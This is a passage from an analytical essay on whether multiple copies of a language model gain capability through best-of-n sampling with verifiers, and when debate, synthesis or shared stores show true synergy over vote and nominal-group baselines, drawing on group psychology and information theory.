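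The same kind of accounting works for scoring models. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on how far best-of-$n$ sampling can shift a model's distribution of answers. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the shift is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

In bits, the formula gives about 5 for 100 samples and 12 for 10,000, but the actual shift can be much smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) notes that other work often treats the formula as exact, and gives an example with two equally likely answers where the shift never exceeds one bit, however many samples the selector chooses from.

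The source of the selector's information also matters. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) distinguishes external resources that supply a finished result, ones that store a result the model produced, and ones that carry out part of the inference. An answer key supplies the finished result. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a random guesser with access to the key needs at most four guesses per question, so a perfect score is no evidence that the guesser has any ability. A proof checker carries out part of the inference. It doesn't contain the proof, and it works just as well on theorems that nobody has proved. If the selector is another instance of the same model, its information comes from the same weights, and the only outside contributors are the prompt and the rule for combining judgements.

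A good checker can be nearly useless without a good source of candidates. The Jacobian conjecture held that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. The paper also verifies the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle, and checks in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Proof checkers had existed for decades, so the missing part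 was the candidate.

### Did the weights have the capability already?

Another objection is that the model could already solve the problem, though rarely, and drawing many samples only elicits that ability.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures capability in a way that fits this view, counting a problem as within a model's potential if any one of many attempts solves it. The paper tests whether reinforcement learning with automatically graded answers, a common method of training models to reason, gives them new abilities. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the models without this training caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before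 the training than after it. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

They acknowledge that random typing would also succeed given an astronomical number of attempts, so they rely on 128 or 1,024 attempts being practical. They also checked by hand whether the rare successes were lucky guesses. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the untrained model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one attempt with a valid chain of reasoning.

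That check points to a difference between a model and a bad dart player. The player's one good throw is as clumsy as the others. A model with a 1% success rate may rarely pick the right approach but carry it out competently when it does, and such a success is hardly a fluke. Still, a 1% success rate isn't reliable, and the objection drops the reliability requirement without replacing it. If succeeding 1% of the time is enough for an ability, then each of the 500 players has the ability to hit the bull's eye. Someone who denies that selection creates a capability therefore can't simply use both the dart players and the low success rate as objections.

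The alternative is to set a threshold, and researchers have chosen different ones. Because a model gives some probability to every possible answer, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, count a problem as within a model's capability only if its success rate is above a small cut-off, typically between 0.1% and 1%. In practice they draw 256 answers, and if none is right, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.2%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, treat a model as incapable if its success rate is below 2.3%, roughly the highest rate still plausible after 128 straight failures, and as capable if the rate is at least 12.5%. They count rates in between as transitional.

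A model that solves a problem 2% of the time is therefore incapable of solving it according to Wang and colleagues, but typically capable according to Kim and colleagues. Wang and colleagues chose the 12.5% threshold because a model with that success rate gets one correct answer in eight attempts on average. However, its chance of getting at least one is only 66%. To have a 95% chance, the model needs a success rate of 31%.

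All these thresholds come from the number of samples that somebody was prepared to draw. This is hard to avoid, because there is no natural dividing line between $10^{-94}$ and 1. But we can state the dependence openly. With a perfect verifier and $n$ attempts, a system reaches reliability $r$ on a problem if the model's success rate is at least

$$1-(1-r)^{1/n}.$$

For 95% reliability, the success rate needed per attempt is 95% with one attempt, 31% with eight, 3% with a hundred and 0.03% with ten thousand. Jaster's point about the driver applies here too. Whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on what the speaker needs, and a large part of that is how many attempts the speaker can run.

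The objection is right that sampling doesn't change the model's success rate on each attempt, but training can. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small model fully solved none of the problems in a family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After staged reinforcement learning, it solved all of them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reconciles such results with the findings of Yue and colleagues. In its experiments, training raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts only when the model had seen little of the task before and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

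Wang and colleagues explain how training can have such a large effect without teaching a model any new step. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time. They call this a new capability of the model. A selector could also have made the untrained model reliable, but it would have needed more than 1,200 attempts at the whole problem for a 95% chance of success, compared with 17 after training.

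So sampling elicits occasional successes from the weights, but reliable success also requires the selector and the budget.

### One instance trying again and again

Even if the attempts and the selector together have a capability, that capability may not depend on having a collective. As with separate pieces of work, one instance can make the 299 attempts in series, clearing its context window after each rejection, with the same chance of success. Votes and scoring models also work on attempts made in series, as long as something stores the answers until the end.

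With a verifier, working in series takes even less compute. If the success rate is 1%, 299 parallel instances always make 299 attempts. A single instance can stop at its first success, so with a limit of 299 attempts it makes about 95 on average. But if each attempt takes six minutes, the parallel group finishes in six minutes, while the single instance may need up to 30 hours.

If an instance with a cleared window counted as a new instance, making the series a collective spread out over time, then anyone who forgets yesterday's attempt at a problem and tries again would also be a collective. The attempts would also still be unconnected, since none affects the content of another.

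### Weights, selector or collective

The best reason to credit the weights is that they explain most of the differences between systems. No selector helps when the success rate on a problem is effectively zero, and almost any verifier is enough when it is 50%. Anyone who obtains the weights can also add the sampling and, for proofs or tested code, the checker, at little expense. But the selector matters too, because the same weights can be reliable with one selector and useless with another.

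The case for a new capability is strongest when there is a deadline. If someone needs the proof within ten minutes, 299 instances can supply it 95% of the time, while a lone instance almost never can. This is a real capability of the group, but parallel copies have the same one when they divide up work.

The capability is most accurately credited to the weights and the selector together, relative to a budget of attempts. "With a proof checker and 299 attempts, this model can prove this theorem" is a testable claim. It meets the reliability requirement, rules out UNIFORM by stating the number of attempts, and is equally true whether the attempts run in parallel or in sequence. The capability is new compared with a single attempt, but it isn't a new capability of the weights, whose success rate stays at 1% per attempt, and it doesn't require a collective.

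On this account, an answer to "can the model do it?" is incomplete until someone names the selector and the budget.

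## What a group has to beat to show synergy

A group shows synergy if it does better than its members would have done without using one another's work, so testing for synergy requires an estimate of how well they would have done. Psychologists who study human groups have argued since the 1950s about how to make that estimate, and only some of their answers make sense for copies of a model.

### What people could have done separately

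The psychologist Ivan Steiner argued in a 1972 book that how to calculate a group's potential depends on the task. In an *additive* task, such as a tug of war, the members' contributions add up. In a *disjunctive* task, such as a mathematics problem, the group hands in one member's answer, so it can do as well as its best member. In a *conjunctive* task, such as climbing a mountain on one rope, everyone has to succeed, so the group can do only as well as its weakest member. Running copies of a model on separate exercises is additive, and looking for one good answer among many samples is disjunctive. Writing a program is conjunctive if each instance writes one component and any bad component breaks the program. If each of five instances independently gets its component right 90% of the time, the program works only 59% of the time.

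Steiner called the result that a group's members make possible its *potential productivity*, and summed up group work in a formula:

$$\text{actual productivity} = \text{potential productivity} - \text{process losses}.$$

A tug-of-war team falls short of its potential when its members pull at different moments or when some of them leave the work to others. Steiner's formula has no term for gains from working together. Later researchers added one, called process gains or synergy, but they still had to measure it from Steiner's potential.

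In 1955, Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon calculated how often a group would solve a puzzle if its members didn't help each other. Earlier experiments had found that groups solved puzzles more often than individuals did. This doesn't by itself show that cooperation helped, because a group is more likely than one person to include somebody who can solve the puzzle alone. The formula for the coverage of $n$ samples, $1-(1-p)^n$, applies to people too. If each person has a 30% chance of solving the puzzle alone, a group of four should succeed 76% of the time without any cooperation.

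Lorge and Solomon's second model covers puzzles with several steps and assumes that the group gets through a step if at least one member can do it. Suppose a puzzle has two steps and each person can do each step 55% of the time, so that a person working alone solves it about 30% of the time. A group of four would then succeed 92% of the time, because a member who can do only the second step can build on another member's first. A group that solved 85% of such puzzles would beat the 76% expected if one member had to solve the whole puzzle alone, but fall short of 92%. It would have gained from interaction but failed to use some of what its members knew.

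Instead of using a formula, an experimenter can have some people work together and others work alone, then pool the results of those who worked alone. Psychologists call the people who worked alone a *nominal group*. Comparisons with nominal groups did a lot of damage to the reputation of brainstorming. *Collective intelligence in teams* (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022) cites an experiment in which groups of Yale undergraduates who brainstormed together produced significantly fewer ideas than nominal groups of the same size.

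A group can also do better than each of its members but no better than a nominal group. When two people see two faint patterns flash by and tell each other how confident they are, they pick the pattern with the stronger contrast more often than either does alone. According to the Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin*, selecting the more confident person's answer, with no discussion, has the same effect.

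### The average member, the best member and the best answer

The psychologist James Larson distinguishes *weak synergy*, where a group does better than its average member, from *strong synergy*, where it does better than its best member. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* describes a typical way to measure both. People rank a list of items alone and then as a group, and the researchers score each ranking by its distance from an expert's. Weak synergy is the group's score minus its members' mean score, and strong synergy is the group's score minus its best member's score.

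Weak synergy is easy to get, since a group that copies its best member has it whenever the members differ. Strong synergy is harder to get, and an older idea, the *assembly bonus effect*, requires even more. The psychologists Barry Collins and Harold Guetzkow proposed in 1964 that a group shows this effect if it does better than its most capable member or any combination of what the members do separately.

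Larry Michaelsen and colleagues published what looked like strong evidence for the effect in 1989. Students in real courses took a test of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions alone, then immediately took it again in groups, and both scores counted towards their grades. Of the 222 groups, 215 scored higher than their best member.

The member with the best score on a whole test is not necessarily the best on each question. Suppose Ann knows the answers to questions 1 and 2, Ben to 2 and 3, and Carla to 1 and 3. Each scores two out of three. If they answer by majority vote, they score three out of three and beat their best member, even though, on each question, two of them already knew the answer.

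Scott Tindale and James Larson therefore compared the groups with a stricter baseline, which psychologists call *truth wins*, in which a group gets a question right whenever at least one member does. The groups never reached it. *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (Tindale, Larson and colleagues, 1992) prints the whole dispute. In it, Tindale and Larson use computer simulations to argue that Michaelsen's team was very unlikely to have found an assembly bonus. The team replied that the simulation was incorrect, that the critics' own replication had too little data, and that they had exaggerated how well laboratory groups do. The critics repeated their position. Whoever was right about the simulation, the results from the 215 groups don't show that students produced answers that none of them had, because comparing total scores doesn't test that.

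Whether "truth wins" is a fair baseline depends on how easily people can recognise a right answer. In their review *Group Cognition*, Levine and Smith (2013) call a task highly *demonstrable* if a member who knows the answer can prove it to the others. On algebra problems and puzzles with an obvious solution, a group usually adopts the right answer once one member proposes it. On vocabulary and general knowledge, a right answer tends to need a second supporter, a pattern called *truth-supported wins*. Jurors cannot prove a verdict to one another, and the largest faction usually prevails. Demonstrability helps human groups identify right answers, roughly as a verifier does when selecting among a model's samples.

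The best evidence that a group of people can outperform the best of the same number working alone comes from a code-breaking game. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues randomly assigned a letter to each of the ten digits. In every trial, the players proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. For example, if A + B gives a two-letter answer beginning with D, D must be 1, since two different digits add up to at most 17. Groups of three, four and five people needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people who played alone, and they proposed more complex equations. Groups of three did as well as groups of five. Pairs did no better than two people working separately, according to Scientific American.

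This counts as strong synergy, since the game verifies answers for both sides. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, by Wiley and Jensen (2006), reports a similar result, with groups of three beating the best individuals of nominal groups on coded arithmetic puzzles. But the advantage is that groups need fewer trials, and trials are only one resource. If each trial is an equation, three people who discuss it for ten minutes have put in half an hour of thought, and a lone player who thought for half an hour about each equation might also need fewer trials.

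Groups do worse when the truth is harder to demonstrate. In another of Laughlin's tasks, players test playing cards one by one to work out a hidden rule, such as "diamonds". A member can show that a proposed rule conflicts with the cards tested so far, but several rules usually fit, and then groups tend to follow the majority. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) found that groups of four matched the best of four individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only the second-best at finding correct ones. A later experiment by Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and colleagues measured a task's complexity by how many components it has and how much they depend on one another. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, teams were more efficient than the most efficient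 individuals on complex tasks but not on simple ones.

### When the members are copies

Members of a human group know different things, so it makes sense to ask which member is best. Five instances with the same weights and prompt all have the same expected score, so none is best in that sense. For them, beating the average member's expected score (weak synergy) is the same as beating the best member's (strong synergy).

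Among identical instances, a best member emerges only after the test, and only by luck. Suppose five instances take a test of 100 questions with two options each, and every instance has a 60% chance of being right on every question. They average 60, and the highest scorer will get about 66. That instance is no better than the others and would be expected to score 60 on a second test. If the best member is instead picked separately for each question, it is right whenever any instance is, so its score equals the group's coverage.

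| Baseline for five instances | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One instance, or the average member | 60 |
| The highest scorer over the whole test | 66 |
| Majority vote (at least three are right) | 68 |
| Truth-supported wins (at least two are right) | 91 |
| Truth wins, or coverage (at least one is right) | 99 |

If the same five instances score 80 after a discussion, they beat their average member, their best member and a vote. They also lost the right answer on about 19 questions where at least one of them had it. Coverage is a fair target if the user has a verifier, because checking five samples with it would have scored 99 without any discussion. Without a verifier, nobody could have picked out those right answers, so the vote is the more reasonable thing to beat.

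This makes some definitions in the AI literature more demanding than they look. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, count a group as collectively intelligent if its output on an input $x$ is better than $\max_i f_i(x)$, the best that any member $i$ produces alone on that input. For instances that draw their answers at random, this means beating coverage with as many samples as there are members, not just the most capable member. Li and colleagues tested MoltBook, a social network of more than two million AI agents, by posting problems there as ordinary users would. The network fell far short of a much lower baseline, a single leading model working alone, mainly because most posts got no reply.

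Copies of a model stop being interchangeable once they have read different material. If only one instance has read the file with the bug, it is the best member for that question. A group of different models also has some members that are better before work starts, so the distinction between weak and strong synergy applies to such a group as it does to a group of people.

### Counting the cost

People in a nominal group spend about as long on a task as people in a real one, but model instances in a discussion can use many times the computation of instances that answer once. That extra computation could have gone into more samples or longer reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's PACE framework separates the effect of adding agents from the effects of more samples and more thinking, mainly through rules that account for this difference in computation.

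The evaluator records thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or verifiers for both the group and its baseline. These six resources are never added together, because there is no set rate for converting minutes into dollars. Before seeing any results, the evaluator announces which resources the comparison will match, and later reports the others as measured.

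PACE then sorts baselines into four categories by what the evaluator has matched.

| Category | The baseline | What a comparison with it can show |
|---|---|---|
| A | One answer, usually with the top token at every step | The total difference, with messages and extra computation mixed together |
| B | Several independent samples and a fixed rule such as a vote | Whether the group beats repeated sampling, though the costs may differ |
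| C | A non-communicating system with the same limit on a named resource, such as thinking tokens | A gain or loss at that limit, and nothing about the other resources |
| D | Non-communicating systems over a range of costs | The gap at the group's own cost |

Behind all four is an ideal that nobody can measure directly. Let $f(B)$ be the best accuracy that any system without messages between threads can reach on a budget $B$. If a group scores $p_A$ on a budget $B_A$, and a single answer scores $p_G$, the apparent gain splits into two parts:

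$$p_A - p_G = \underbrace{[\,p_A - f(B_A)\,]}_{\text{coordination effect}} + \underbrace{[\,f(B_A) - p_G\,]}_{\text{compute effect}}.$$

The compute effect is the gain the extra budget could have produced without any messages. The coordination effect is what remains, and it can be negative. In practice, the score of a real baseline has to stand in for $f$. In Choi and colleagues' figures, a plain vote over the first answers beat the debate that followed. Using that vote as the baseline gives a coordination effect of at most −0.031. The effect could be lower still, because a better non-communicating system might have outscored the vote.

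The coordination effect is specific to a group and its prompts and message routes. The best possible communicating group cannot do worse than $f$, because its members could ignore their messages.

Baselines rarely use exactly as many tokens as the group, so PACE has a rule for unequal budgets. A baseline can refute a gain only if it used no more tokens than the group, and support one only if it used at least as many. Suppose a group scores 80% using 40,000 tokens. If a vote also scores 80% using 30,000 tokens, the group has shown no gain from communication, since a system without messages did as well with fewer tokens. If a vote scores 75% using 50,000 tokens, the group has beaten it with fewer tokens. But if the vote scores 75% using 30,000 tokens, or 82% using 50,000, the difference in tokens might account for the difference in score, and the comparison is inconclusive. Even a group that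 beats the vote might still lose to a single long thread on the same budget.

### Forty-seven samples

It is easy to underestimate how many samples a discussion is worth. Suppose a question takes up $c$ tokens and an answer $\ell$ tokens, so one sample costs $c+\ell$. If $K$ agents each answer in $T$ rounds, they make $KT$ calls, which cost $KT(c+\ell)$ tokens. In every round after the first, each agent also reads the latest answers of the other $K-1$, which adds $(T-1)K(K-1)\ell$ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that the same tokens would buy:

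$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}.$$

With a question of 200 tokens and answers of 800, $r$ is 0.8. Five agents who talk for three rounds then use as many tokens as

$$5\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 5\cdot 4\cdot 0.8 = 15 + 32 = 47$$

single samples. Someone who compared them with a vote among five samples, one for each agent, would give the baseline about a ninth of the group's tokens. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of agents, so ten agents cost as much as 174 samples. If the five agents reread every answer from all earlier rounds, including their own, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for that case gives 75.

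The five instances scored 80 points after their discussion, while a vote among five scored 68. But a majority of 47 instances, each right 60% of the time, is right on about 92 questions. Real votes gain less because real questions vary in difficulty. Still, a larger vote might do better than a group that beats a vote among five.

A baseline can also be matched to the group on spending or elapsed time instead of tokens. Most of the 47,000 tokens in this example are ones the agents read, and providers usually charge less for those than for tokens a model writes. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the discussion costs as much as about 23 samples. But the discussion takes longer, because its three rounds have to run in sequence, while 47 samples can run at once and finish in the time of one answer. The same group could therefore lose to a baseline with equal tokens and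 beat one with equal spending.

PACE lets a thread read its own earlier outputs, so in the case of the lemma that was hard to find and easy to use, the lone worker may keep notes between windows. Nine threads that each search for the lemma and then finish the proof from their own notes succeed with probability $1-0.91^9$, or 57%. The relay of nine searchers and a finisher succeeded 55% of the time with about the same number of sessions, so it shows no synergy over threads with notes. The relay would compare better if the exercise needed several hard lemmas and there was time for only a couple of sessions, because few threads would find all the lemmas, while the group could pool what it found. That advantage shows up only if the evaluator matches elapsed time along with other resources.

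### Information that nobody has alone

"Synergy" has another meaning in information theory, which has nothing to do with beating a baseline. Suppose three people each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One person, or two who pool their results, can only guess, because any unseen coin makes odd and even equally likely. All three together know the answer. *Mutual information*, written $I$, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is zero between the answer and any two coins, and one bit between the answer and all three.

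For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, the usual decomposition is

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S,$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information that only one source has, $R$ is what both have, and $S$ is the synergy, which exists only in the combination. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this to ask whether a group of model instances behaves as more than a set of separate individuals.

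In one guessing game, ten instances of GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The instances couldn't see one another's guesses, didn't know how many players there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. This is hard for copies of the same model. If all ten always name the same number, the total is a multiple of ten and can never hit a target of 437. If they all react to the feedback in the same way, the total swings back and forth. To reach the target, some instances have to raise their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

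Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each instance had a persona with a name, a job and a personality, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One measure of synergy took two agents at a time and calculated how much their present guesses, only in combination, revealed about their next ones. Another asked whether the group's total error $V$ predicted its own next value better than the separate guesses $X_k$ did:

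$$I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

Small samples can make these measures look positive by chance, so Riedl compared them with values from shuffled data. Both were significantly positive in all three conditions. For the second measure, this result depends on pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below the usual 5% threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce.

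The guesses of three agents together carried significant information about the group's next error only when the agents received the extra instruction. More of these groups also had agents with stable habits of their own. But groups in all three conditions succeeded about equally often. Neither higher synergy nor higher redundancy, the information that agents have in common, predicted success on its own, though groups with both did better. A further analysis suggested that the instruction raised success indirectly by raising synergy, but the effect was small and just missed statistical significance. Three other models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, succeeded more often with personas and the instruction than without them.

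A group can have a lot of informational synergy and still be a bad way to do the job. Riedl does not try to show that the groups beat a lone agent, and in this game they probably wouldn't. A single player who chose the whole total could halve the range with each guess and find any target up to 1,000 in ten guesses. In preliminary runs of the ten-player version of the game, with group size varied from 3 to 15, each extra player cut the odds of success by about 8%.

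A group can also gain from interaction without any informational synergy. Suppose two instances are given the same exercise, and one spots an arithmetic slip in the other's proof. The exercise already contained everything needed to find the answer, so the instance that spotted the slip had no information that the other lacked. It helped by correctly doing a step that the other had got wrong.

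## How copies can gain by reading one another's outputs

An instance can correct an error in another's proof only if the proof is in its context window. Synergy therefore depends on which instances read which outputs, and developers arrange this in a few standard ways.

### Debate, revision, synthesis and shared stores

In a *debate*, each copy first answers the question alone. In each later round, it receives the question and the previous round's answers, then writes a new answer. After a set number of rounds, a vote over the latest answers decides the result. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares several versions with five copies. Each copy may read all the answers or, to save tokens, only some of them, or a central copy may read them all and write the revision for the round.

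In *critique and revision*, the loop that Google DeepMind's Aletheia runs, one copy writes and another criticizes. The writer can also criticize its own work, but a critic with an empty context window reads the proof without the reasoning that led to any mistakes. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) hypothesize that such a critic may share fewer of the writer's errors, but say this still needs testing.

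In *synthesis*, which developers often call mixture-of-agents, several copies write drafts independently, and another copy reads them all and writes a new answer. For essays and other outputs that a program can't choose between by vote, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this simple arrangement as the baseline that a longer discussion should have to beat. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, try a version of synthesis with assigned roles, where two copies solve the question, one extracts the relevant facts and one looks for pitfalls. Their main arrangement is a relay, in which a planner breaks the question into ordered steps and each copy passes its result to the next.

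Copies can also search by building on a *shared store* of partial results, such as Cogentic's ledger or the codebase of Carlini's compiler agents. A copy takes something from the store, tries to extend it, and adds any result that passes a check. Later copies can build on that result without communicating with the copy that wrote it.

*Multi-Agent Constraint Factorization Reveals Latent Invariant Solution Structure* (Scofield, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why taking turns on a shared draft might help, even if all the copies have the same information. In its model, each copy moves the draft to the nearest version that meets its own requirement. For example, if the draft is a point in a plane, one copy might require it to lie on the horizontal axis and another might require it to lie on the diagonal $y=x$. Starting at $(8,0)$, the point moves to $(4,4)$, then $(4,0)$, then $(2,2)$, and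 approaches $(0,0)$, the only point that meets both requirements. Scofield argues that a single agent that enforces all the requirements at once generally can't reach such solutions. The proof treats each edit as an exact projection onto a convex set, which is very different from how a language model edits text. It also doesn't rule out that one instance could reach the same solution by applying the two requirements in turn.

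### Why a message adds no information

Tran and Kiela have an argument that messages between copies can't improve on a single good reader. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that one instance could have in its context, and $M$ the messages that a group writes on the basis of $C$. The messages depend on the answer only through $C$, so the *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory, gives

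$$I(Y;C)\;\ge\;I(Y;M).$$

Anyone who has $C$ can write the messages $M$ themselves and then answer exactly as a reader of the messages would. The best possible reader of $C$ therefore makes no more errors than the best possible reader of $M$.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a related result for groups. Let $X_{\text{shared}}$ be what every copy sees and $X_1,\dots,X_K$ the evidence that only one copy sees. If the private evidence adds nothing, so that

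$$I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_K\mid X_{\text{shared}})=0,$$

then the whole transcript $H$ of the discussion adds nothing either, and $I(Y;H\mid X_{\text{shared}})=0$. Copies with the same prompt always meet this condition, because they differ only in their random draws, which contain no clue to the answer.

Both theorems assume a reader who makes perfect use of its context, but real readers have limited computation. For example, the question of which two primes multiply to 8,051 already determines its answer, so the message "try 83" contains no information in the theorem's sense. It would still help a reader who is bad at factoring, since dividing 8,051 by 83 gives 97. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which studies what language models can infer from fixed data, makes the general point that the inequality caps the information available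 but doesn't determine how much of it a procedure with finite computation can use.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that the theorem does not determine whether debate or voting does better with the same number of tokens. Reading another copy's work, thinking longer and drawing more samples are all ways to use computation on the shared prompt.

### Evidence that no copy has in full

The theorems also allow messages to help when no copy has all the evidence. Suppose three copies each hold one bit, a 0 or a 1, and must say whether the sum of the bits is odd. As in the puzzle of the three coin flips, a copy on its own can only guess, but if the copies send one another their bits, all three can be right every time.

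The copies can solve this problem without reading one another's messages. If each reports its bit, a short program can add them up. A vote can also do better than chance if the copies agree beforehand that each will answer "odd" when its bit is 0 and "even" when its bit is 1. The majority is then right in six of the eight possible cases. Both methods work only because somebody knew in advance how the pieces of evidence combine. There is no such rule for combining three reports on why a bridge failed, so some copy has to read them all.

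Letting one copy read all the evidence from the start usually works even better than splitting it among copies that read one another's outputs. Splitting makes sense when no copy is allowed to see all the evidence, for example because the records belong to different hospitals, or when the evidence is too long for one context window.

A group may fail to use evidence that its members hold between them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a *hidden profile*, a task that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985 to study how human groups pool information. Five copies of a small Llama model chose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six private criteria that favoured the right one. A single call with all the evidence was right on 92.5% of the problems. After debating, the five copies were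 right on 18.2%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Every copy mentioned both of its private criteria in only 6% of the problems.

### How a debate can lose a right answer

Now suppose the copies have the same evidence. Choi and colleagues model a debate in which each copy has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight. When a copy reads the others' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for each copy that gave it.

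Suppose five copies each put weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each is right 60% of the time. Each copy then reads all five answers, including its own. On average three are right and two are wrong, which raises its weights to an average of 6 and 4, so its expected chance of being right is still 60%. Choi and colleagues call this expected chance the copy's belief, and prove that it stays the same from round to round whenever the average belief of the copies it reads equals its own. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual copies also stayed nearly flat over the rounds.

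Anchan and Sen point out that a vote can change even when the average belief doesn't. In the example, a vote is right 68% of the time before the debate and 67% after one round. Each copy is as reliable as before, but the copies now agree more often, so the vote draws on less independent evidence.

The model counts answers but ignores the arguments for them. If right answers come with better arguments, they should get more weight. When each right answer counts 1.5 times as much as a wrong one, the expected belief in the example rises from 60% to about 65% in one round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a similar term, the copy's own critique of what it has read, and proves that belief drifts upwards if the critique favours the truth. Its method trains models to make such critiques.

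Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, use confidence to produce a similar drift. Each copy rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and the others give confident answers more weight. This helps only if right answers tend to get higher scores, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to train copies to report accurate scores and to use the scores they read. At least one copy must also start with a right answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat a majority vote. Their proof assumes that at least one of the starting answers is correct.

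Debate can also do active harm. Suppose that in each round a copy with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability $a$, and a copy with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the copies is right, the expected change in one round is

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is zero at

$$p^{*}=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls this the conformity-to-truth threshold. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, it is 0.67. A group that starts at 80% gains 4 percentage points from copies that correct themselves and loses 8 from copies that abandon a right answer, so it falls to 76%. A group that starts at 50% gains 10 points, loses 5, and rises to 55%. Wrong copies are twice as likely to switch as right ones, but the first group still declines because it has four times as many right copies as wrong ones. In further rounds both groups approach 67%.

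The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ don't depend on what the other copies say, which is unrealistic. In logs from the hidden-profile test, a copy that had chosen the wrong candidate switched away from it only 4% of the time when its four peers had chosen it too, but 63% of the time when the messages came from unrelated problems. A group with a wrong majority may therefore get stuck far below the threshold. The same study found this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, where all five copies agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently.

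### Checks from outside, and critics with other blind spots

An outside check can stop copies from abandoning right answers. Suppose a program accepts 90% of the changes from wrong to right and only 10% of the changes from right to wrong. The rates in the example become $a=0.18$ and $b=0.01$. The threshold rises from 67% to 95%, so the group that started at 80% now improves.

Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in a copy's answer as soon as it was right. This raised the score after five rounds of debate from 50% to 68% on a set of formal logic questions. Users don't have an answer key, but the result indicates how much accuracy debates lose when copies abandon right answers.

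Copies that don't communicate can also use any such check. Suppose five copies, each right 80% of the time, answer independently, and a check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. By Iyengar's formula, returning an accepted answer gives the right one 97% of the time, more than the 95% that the individual copies in the debate can approach. So a check at the end helps selection at least as much as it helps interaction.

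The result changes if the checker can test partial results. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a copy gets each right 70% of the time. It completes the proof 2.8% of the time, and five complete attempts with a perfect checker succeed 13% of the time. Now suppose all five copies try each step, and the checker picks out a correct version for them to continue from. The group then succeeds 98% of the time. Both methods use a total of 50 attempts at individual steps. A shared store with a checker has the same advantage, because one copy's mistake in step seven doesn't waste another's correct work on step six.

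Tang and colleagues proved that a group's relative advantage over a single instance grows without limit as tasks get deeper. Anchan and Sen attribute the theorem to this effect and note that it allows the group several tries at each step and the single instance only one, without accounting for the extra computation. The ten-step example avoids that problem because the budgets are equal. But one instance could also retry each step until the checker accepts it, so the gain comes from checking early, and having several copies mainly saves time.

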